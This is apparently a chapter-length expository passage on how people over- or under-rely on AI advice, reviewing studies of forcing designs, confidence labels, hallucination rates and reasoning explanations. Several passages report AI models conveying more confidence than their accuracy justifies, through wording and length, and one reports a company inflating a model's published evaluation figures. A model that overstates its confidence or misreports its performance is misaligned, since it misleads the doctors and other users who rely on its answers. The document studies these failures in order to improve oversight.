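Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements.

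Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 American adults online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

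| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was no higher. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing design and 72 per cent without one, so the designs apparently also made people reject some good suggestions.

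Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. On these figures, a forcing design gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it helps only if the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. That threshold is uncertain, because the overall difference between the designs was only one point and could be due to chance. But it suggests that forcing people to think is most useful with mediocre tools and could do harm with excellent ones, unless the design can be changed so that users reject fewer good suggestions.

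People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, liking and trust fell more, and these drops were unlikely to be due to chance, although these people also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its design by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick the one with which users do worst when the AI is wrong.

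The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. In the design that made people wait, participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, although it didn't need the time. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that such a pause could make the answer seem more thoughtful, which might weaken the doubt the pause was meant to encourage. Tan and colleagues also warn that artificial pauses can be deceptive when users can't tell why they are waiting, and dangerous in urgent work. It would be more honest to tell the doctor that the recommendation is being held back to give her time to form her own opinion. Even so, waiting 30 seconds for each of 40 recommendations would take 20 minutes of her shift.

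People also do not always use a wait to think. Only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment described using the time productively, for example by rereading the instructions. However, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) had reported that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it was slow. Park and colleagues suggested that a slower response might suit important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole.

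Later tests of forcing designs have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment it cites, people who saw part of an AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution worked better. Deciding first made almost no difference to the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment, and Everett and colleagues' physicians scored slightly lower when they answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis.

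One reason for these disappointing results may be that most forcing designs interrupt people on every question, including the many that the AI gets right. If Buçinca and colleagues had used their designs only on questions the AI got wrong, people would have found the right ingredient about 61 per cent of the time, rather than 56 or 57. No designer could pick out those questions perfectly, but a tool that estimated which of its answers were doubtful might achieve part of that gain without slowing people down on the rest.

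## Telling users how confident the AI is

Many tools indicate how doubtful an answer is by attaching a confidence score, such as 60 or 90 per cent, to each recommendation. Whether the score is accurate is a question of confidence calibration, the match between how sure a tool claims to be and how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 recommendations labelled 90 per cent are right. (Lee and See used "calibration" for a person's trust. Here it describes the tool's own scores.)

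### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a tool's answers into groups with similar confidence scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

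Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations with 90 per cent confidence, and 70 are right. It makes another 100 with 60 per cent confidence, and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group contains half the recommendations, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Suppose a doctor would be right 75 per cent of the time in both groups without the tool, but follows it whenever the label is 90 per cent. In those 100 cases she will be right 70 times instead of 75. If the label had been accurate, she would have been right 90 times.

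Correcting the label to 70 per cent would prevent the loss, because she would then use her own judgement. But the tool would never help her, since she outperforms it in both groups. To help, it would have to identify cases where it outperforms her.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The tool in the example is right in 130 of 200 cases, so if it labelled every recommendation 65 per cent, its calibration error would be zero, but the doctor would learn nothing about which ones to doubt. Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tool with two labels scores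 only 0.55.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' confidence typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. This is well above chance, but many wrong answers still get high confidence. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time can reduce this to 5 per cent only by withholding more than half of its right answers.

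### Logic puzzles with confidence labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is accurate or misleading. They gave 184 adults 20 fairly hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, with a label in Italian describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer.

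The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right. People working alone in a pilot study had solved only about 26 per cent of the puzzles, so the advice was more accurate than people's unaided judgement. On eight puzzles the confidence label fitted the advice, with right answers labelled high and wrong answers labelled low. On seven the label was misleading, because right answers were labelled low or wrong answers were labelled high. The other five were labelled medium.

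Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues report the odds that people accepted or resisted the advice. The table converts these to percentages, assuming they are simple odds of one outcome against the other.

| Label | AI right, person wrong at first: corrected the answer | AI wrong, person right at first: gave up the right answer |
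|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 65% | 32% |
| Medium confidence | 41% | 7% |
| Low confidence | 14% | 12% |

The high-confidence label made people accept more advice, both good and bad. The low-confidence label helped people keep most of their right answers, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, it led them to keep their wrong answer about six times in seven.

Participants gave the confidence labels too much weight. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels fitted the advice, little better than a coin toss, yet participants rated advice labelled high as more useful than advice labelled low (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label fitted the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

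The 20-point gain is probably more than any real tool could achieve, because if the labels are always accurate, people can tell from them which suggestions are right. Calibration is normally measured over many answers, so a well-calibrated tool is still wrong on a fifth of the answers it labels 80 per cent. The puzzles may also explain part of the result, since every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle. People gave up right answers slightly less often with the medium label than with the low one, perhaps by chance or perhaps because it was easier to be sure about the medium-label puzzles.

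### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a more realistic fault, in which a tool's confidence scores are somewhat too high or too low on average. They asked 126 people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, then made a final choice. After ten practice photographs, they judged another 30. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60 per cent for one, 70 for another and 80 for the third. Without the AI, people were right about 65 per cent of the time.

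Few participants noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29 per cent of the group with the underconfident AI and 26 per cent of the group with the overconfident AI answered correctly, less than random guessing would give. Most thought its confidence was about right. They had little way to tell, because nobody had told them which answers were correct.

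In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same tasks to another 126 people but told them at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice, participants also learned whether each of their final answers was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then correctly identified the fault. The table compares the two experiments. The first two columns of figures include photographs on which the person and the AI already agreed, which makes the shares who switched to correct advice look low.

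| AI's average confidence | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not told | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not told | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, told | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, told | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

A ten-point error in the AI's average confidence lowered people's accuracy by about five points, or roughly 40 per cent of what they could have gained from its advice. Telling them about the error hardly helped. People warned that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and they were not reliably more accurate than people who received no warning.

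Participants lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. The sensible response would have been to correct the scores by ten points and keep using them.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, a gap twice as large as the real one. A person who applied that correction would have read an average score of 80 per cent as 60, which is below the accuracy of people working alone. But this can't be the main explanation, because the group with the underconfident AI received the reverse example. That should have made them rely on the AI more, yet their reliance barely changed.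 People who learn that a tool's confidence scores are inaccurate seem to start doubting its answers too.

It would therefore be better to correct the scores before anyone sees them. A hospital with records of a tool's past recommendations could check what share of those labelled 90 per cent confident were right, and change the label to match. The hospital would need to repeat the correction whenever its mix of patients or the software changed.

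Some researchers have suggested that tools should exaggerate their confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as many do. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, however, people accepted more wrong advice from an overconfident AI than from a well-calibrated one, and no more correct advice. Exaggeration is also a form of deception, and it would become harmful if the tool got worse or its users got better.

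### When the user knows no more than the model

Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment on this, in which 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and an AI's, earning five cents if the final prediction was right and losing two if it was wrong. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

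The confidence scores had the intended effect on reliance. When the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, people who could see the scores chose its prediction significantly more often than people who couldn't. Without the scores, people relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. But seeing the scores didn't make people's final predictions reliably more accurate.

Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of its confidence. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, so those who rejected its prediction tended to replace it with a worse one. When it was sure, people mostly agreed with it already, so seeing the score could change few decisions. Participants would have done best by following the AI every time, whatever its confidence score.

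Zhang and colleagues concluded that confidence scores might improve decisions if people had information the AI lacked. They had tried to give half the participants this advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, from the AI those participants used, and telling them so. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. But the AI was 83 per cent accurate in testing without this fact and 84 per cent with it, so the participants had gained almost no advantage.

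The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because each version had only nine participants. An emergency doctor might gain more from a low confidence score than they did. If she has seen that the patient's leg is swollen and the record doesn't mention it, she can replace the tool's doubtful recommendation with something better than a guess.

### What wording and length convey

Percentages, labels and the coloured lights that physicians saw in Qazi's trial all show confidence separately from the advice. Chatbots usually convey confidence only through the wording and length of their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use wording and length to judge how likely an answer is to be right.

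A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 participants read the model's answer and explanation, without seeing these figures, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

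| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers had included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and participants may reasonably have expected better. People's difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because a general belief that chatbots are accurate doesn't explain it.

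In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues paired each answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. People adjusted their estimates to the phrase. They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, so a model could gain people's trust just by writing more. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

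The researchers suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities justify. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Once a model has given an answer, it may also tend to continue with text that supports that answer. Both reasons could apply equally to the reasoning some models show before they answer.

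Researchers tested whether it helped to match the phrase expressing confidence to the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their second set of experiments, keeping only the cases in which the phrase happened to fit, rather than showing matched answers to a new group. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

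However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the matched cases. They gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who knew when to doubt the model still had no better answer of their own. They might have done better if they could have looked things up when the model said it was unsure.

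These models are far weaker than current ones, and newer models may word their answers differently. The finding that readers mistook length for a sign of accuracy should last longer.

### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by not answering. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that expected calibration error misses much of what matters in language models, particularly when they are agents that must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. Declining to answer is the simplest decision of this kind, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do it.

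Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools. Their instructions were to answer only if confident, because declining was better than giving a wrong answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

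Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, the rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate isn't the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, lists a rate of 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

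Suppose two models can each answer 70 of a doctor's 100 questions correctly, and never give partial answers. The model with a rate of 4 per cent answers about one of the other 30 wrongly and declines 29. The model with a rate of 59 per cent answers about 18 wrongly and declines 12. When the first model gives an answer, it is wrong about one time in 60, compared with about one time in five for the second. The second model would badly mislead a doctor who had learned from the first that a definite answer is nearly always right, even though both can answer the same number of questions correctly.

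Models differ in how many questions they answer correctly, though, so the rate alone is a poor guide to which one to trust. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79 per cent. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must be wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it doesn't get right, but only about 13 per cent of the answers it gives, leaving partial answers aside.

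Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from 2025, had a much lower hallucination rate of 26 per cent on the original test, but it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions incorrectly, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

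Reported hallucination rates can also measure different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51 per cent at maximum effort. With a gap that large, the two tests almost certainly differed in their questions or in what they counted. Neither figure shows how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, where questions are often easier and it can search the web.

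Trust may not carry over even between versions from one company. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 92 per cent, so it almost never declined a question it couldn't answer, and a definite answer was hardly any sign of a correct one. GPT-6 Astra cut the rate to 51 per cent while answering slightly more questions correctly. (The later figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a real rise, because the company had removed the easiest questions from the test in October.) A doctor who had learned to double-check everything the old model told her could reasonably check somewhat less after the update, but the wording of the new model's answers wouldn't necessarily show her that.

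## Showing users the AI's reasoning

A doctor who sees that a tool is 90 per cent confident still doesn't know why it recommends treating for a clot. Many tools therefore display reasons. Some highlight the entries in a patient's record that most influenced the recommendation, and some add a paragraph justifying it. Others show a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. Designers hope users will accept advice when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. This can work only if the reasons for wrong answers look worse than the reasons for right ones, and if users have the knowledge and time to notice.

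### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

In several early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they followed its advice blindly.

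Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for a logic answer.

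On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its explanation. Explanations brought no reliable gain in any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

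Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. They may have noticed that the AI made obvious mistakes and stopped deferring to it.

The overall result doesn't seem to be due to poor explanations, because highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own. The explanations may have added little because the AI's confidence scores already showed readers roughly where to look for mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half where its confidence was lower.

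### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. In their main example, an AI states that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

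Even a bad adviser can be useful if its answers are this easy to check. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. A user who is right 80 per cent of the time without the AI can accept its right answers, decide the other cases alone and reach 82 per cent. A user who is right half the time without it reaches 55 per cent.

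A small change to the task can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest one. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld expect users would need to see the shortest path to each. An invalid path is also weak evidence that no path exists. The AI may have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, so a person who notices the flaw still has to solve the maze to check the answer.

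When an AI classifies a review as positive, highlighting the words that influenced it doesn't let the reader confirm that the classification is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI highlights praise for a film's special effects but misses the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights would see good evidence for the wrong answer. By contrast, a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace, if the source is reliable.

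Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 earlier tests of explanations. They classified only five as involving explanations that let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed a benefit from explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known. One of their five successes is a quiz study that Bansal and colleagues had listed as a failure, because the AI was better than the best human players. The count therefore adds only modest support to the theory, which is plausible mainly because of the maze argument.

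An AI's explanation would probably help an emergency doctor more if it gave her facts she could check. If the AI says "The patient had knee surgery nine days ago and the left calf is swollen," she can confirm both facts in a minute. They don't prove that there is a clot, but they could give her a good reason to change her mind. She has nothing to inspect if the AI only says "This patient's profile resembles past clot cases."

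### Exam answers with five kinds of explanation

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether language models' explanations help people who can't easily check the answer. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of an explanation but would have struggled to solve most of the problems.

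Each person judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers, and a second also saw the model's full reasoning trace. A third saw another model's summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

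*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that developers who use Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.3 can get the reasoning text, while OpenAI provides summaries and hides the text itself.

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of answers judged correct that are really wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

This differs from the share of wrong answers that people accept, but one can be calculated from the other. People who saw the reasoning trace judged 64.5 per cent of all answers correct, and 41.9 per cent of those were wrong, so they accepted wrong answers in 27 per cent of all cases. Since half of the answers were wrong, they accepted 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

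| What people saw | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |

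According to the abstract, reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative, and they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. The introduction adds that traces significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. The figures don't support this, and if anything, the traces helped. False trust was highest with the answer alone. People accepted almost the same share of wrong answers with the trace as without it, but the share of right answers they accepted was 15 percentage points higher with the trace.

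The significance tests do not support the claim either. Palod and colleagues compared every group with the group that saw arguments for and against, and never compared the trace directly with the answer alone. On wrong answers, the only reliable difference was between the group that saw a one-sided argument and the group that saw both sides. The benefit of the trace is just as unproven, because each group was small and each person judged only four right answers.

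The criticism of one-sided arguments has better support. People who saw them accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers, the highest share in any group, and rated the arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But the arguments couldn't have shown how it did so, because a different model wrote them afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

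However, when people called a reasoning trace helpful, they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. A trace that felt helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct. But people rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already rejected the conclusion.

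### Arguments for and against an answer

Showing both sides had the most promising results. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, and their judgements were significantly more accurate in the main analysis (p = 0.032). But a simpler comparison in the same appendix estimates the gain at 7 points, with a range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 17. The advantage over reasoning traces did not extend to overall accuracy, which was 60.4 per cent against 60.5.

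Arguments on both sides led people to reject more wrong answers, and traces led them to accept more right ones. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. Encouraging doubt is more useful when the AI is wrong half the time. If it were right nine times in ten and people responded in the same way, they would judge about 72 per cent of its answers correctly with traces and 66 per cent with arguments on both sides. They would do better still by accepting every answer. These figures are only a guide, because people might trust such an AI more after using it for a while.

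One problem in the study asked for an integral, which the AI solved correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the solution. A model can produce objections like these to any piece of algebra. They would be more useful if they pointed to a particular line for the reader to check.

In an earlier, similar study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants saw evidence for the AI's top two answers, and others saw evidence for both only when the AI was unsure. Neither version reliably improved decisions, although the second seemed to make people less willing to follow doubtful advice. As with confidence scores, people who learn to doubt an answer may have nothing better to replace it with. Palod and colleagues' study avoids this difficulty because participants only had to say whether the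 answer was correct, but a doctor who rejects a recommendation still has to treat the patient.

### Which errors readers notice

Reasoning is harder to check when the flaw is an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the AI to make similar judgements.

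| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since people reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound reasoning, some of the "detected" omissions were probably lucky guesses. People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who found one trusted it much less (1.99). So people responded sensibly to the errors they saw, and their trust was too high mainly because they missed the others.

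Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions were also the most common fault, affecting about 56 to 68 per cent of samples. Some of these omissions may be harmless. A person explaining why it's wrong to push someone off a ladder doesn't usually add that falling hurts, and readers may have taken a missing step as too obvious to state. In the emergency department, however, the missing step could be checking whether the patient already takes a blood thinner.

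Using another AI to check the reasoning would help less than one might expect, since the six models were also worse at detecting omissions than other errors. When asked to look for errors in general, they caught 31 per cent of omissions. When asked to look for omissions specifically, they caught 90 per cent but also raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They did so 40.5 per cent of the time when the reasoning contained words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 50.4 per cent when it contained words like "might" and "perhaps". Their trust in the AI and agreement with its verdict hardly changed. The averages don't show whether confident wording made people miss real errors or made them less willing to report any, including ones that weren't there. The effect seems to have been strongest for omissions, which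 suggests that people did miss some real errors because of the wording.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors. People may stop checking once they like the answer, or finding an error may give them a reason to disagree. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't separate these explanations. They had asked all participants directly to look for errors, so ordinary readers would probably miss more.

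### Formats that people like

A clearer layout might make errors in an AI's reasoning easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts with 50 volunteers recruited in university classes. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in all six layouts. The researchers then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked the volunteers to find it.

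| Format | Favourite of | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

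The plan-first format was the most popular but among the worst for locating errors, and plain steps were the best. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference and performance diverge. That is true of the plan-first format, but it won by only 13 votes to 11, and the two formats tied for second were the two best for locating errors. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, since they are consistent with counts as small as two in 26 for plain steps and five in 24 for the series of smaller problems. The safest conclusion is that a company couldn't have picked the best format from people's preferences alone.

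*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, August 2026) found a similar gap. It tested reasoning designed for readers rather than for the model's own performance. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, and readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. Eighty people checked a model's solutions to four school mathematics problems. Two of the solutions were wrong, and participants could tell the model where it had made a mistake.

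People rated the new format easier to use and more useful than ordinary reasoning, but they judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those who read ordinary reasoning. When people spotted a mistake, their feedback led to a right answer 36 per cent of the time with the new format and 60 per cent with ordinary reasoning. Both differences could be due to chance. The feedback comparison also leaves out everyone who never recognised a mistake, which was about two-thirds of the people with the new format and fewer than half of the others. The new solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the tidier layout.

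Readers can easily mistake length for a sign of accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues found with chatbot answers. A long reasoning trace may also mean a longer wait, and the wait itself can make an answer seem more thoughtful. Companies that judge explanations by satisfaction surveys will tend to favor longer traces and longer waits.

### Sources and inconsistencies

Some features of an answer seem to help people doubt it when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, much as Bansal and colleagues had found, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

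This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since readers can open a source and check it. But a source can also reassure people who never open it, or who think it supports more than it does. The physicians described earlier usually gave in to wrong advice when it came with a source they thought supported it. Kim and colleagues also expect that broken links or poor sources wouldn't help. The value of a source depends on whether it settles the question and whether the user reads it.

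Contradictions are useful because the reader can notice them without knowing the subject. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a doctor who has a minute could ask twice. If one answer is to treat and the other is to wait, she knows not to rely on either. Matching answers are less informative, because a model can repeat a mistake.

Better evidence may lower people's trust without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and shows findings that the answer left out, which helps with the problem of omissions because readers no longer have to notice them on their own.

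Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using two versions of a tool, one with ordinary citations and one with more detailed evidence. They trusted the AI significantly less after using the detailed version, but they didn't change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of extra editing to limited time and the mental effort of checking. The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a researcher who checks a sentence and finds it accurate should leave it alone. Still, people gain little from the evidence if they become more suspicious but accept the same text anyway.

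### Whether the reasoning is what produced the answer

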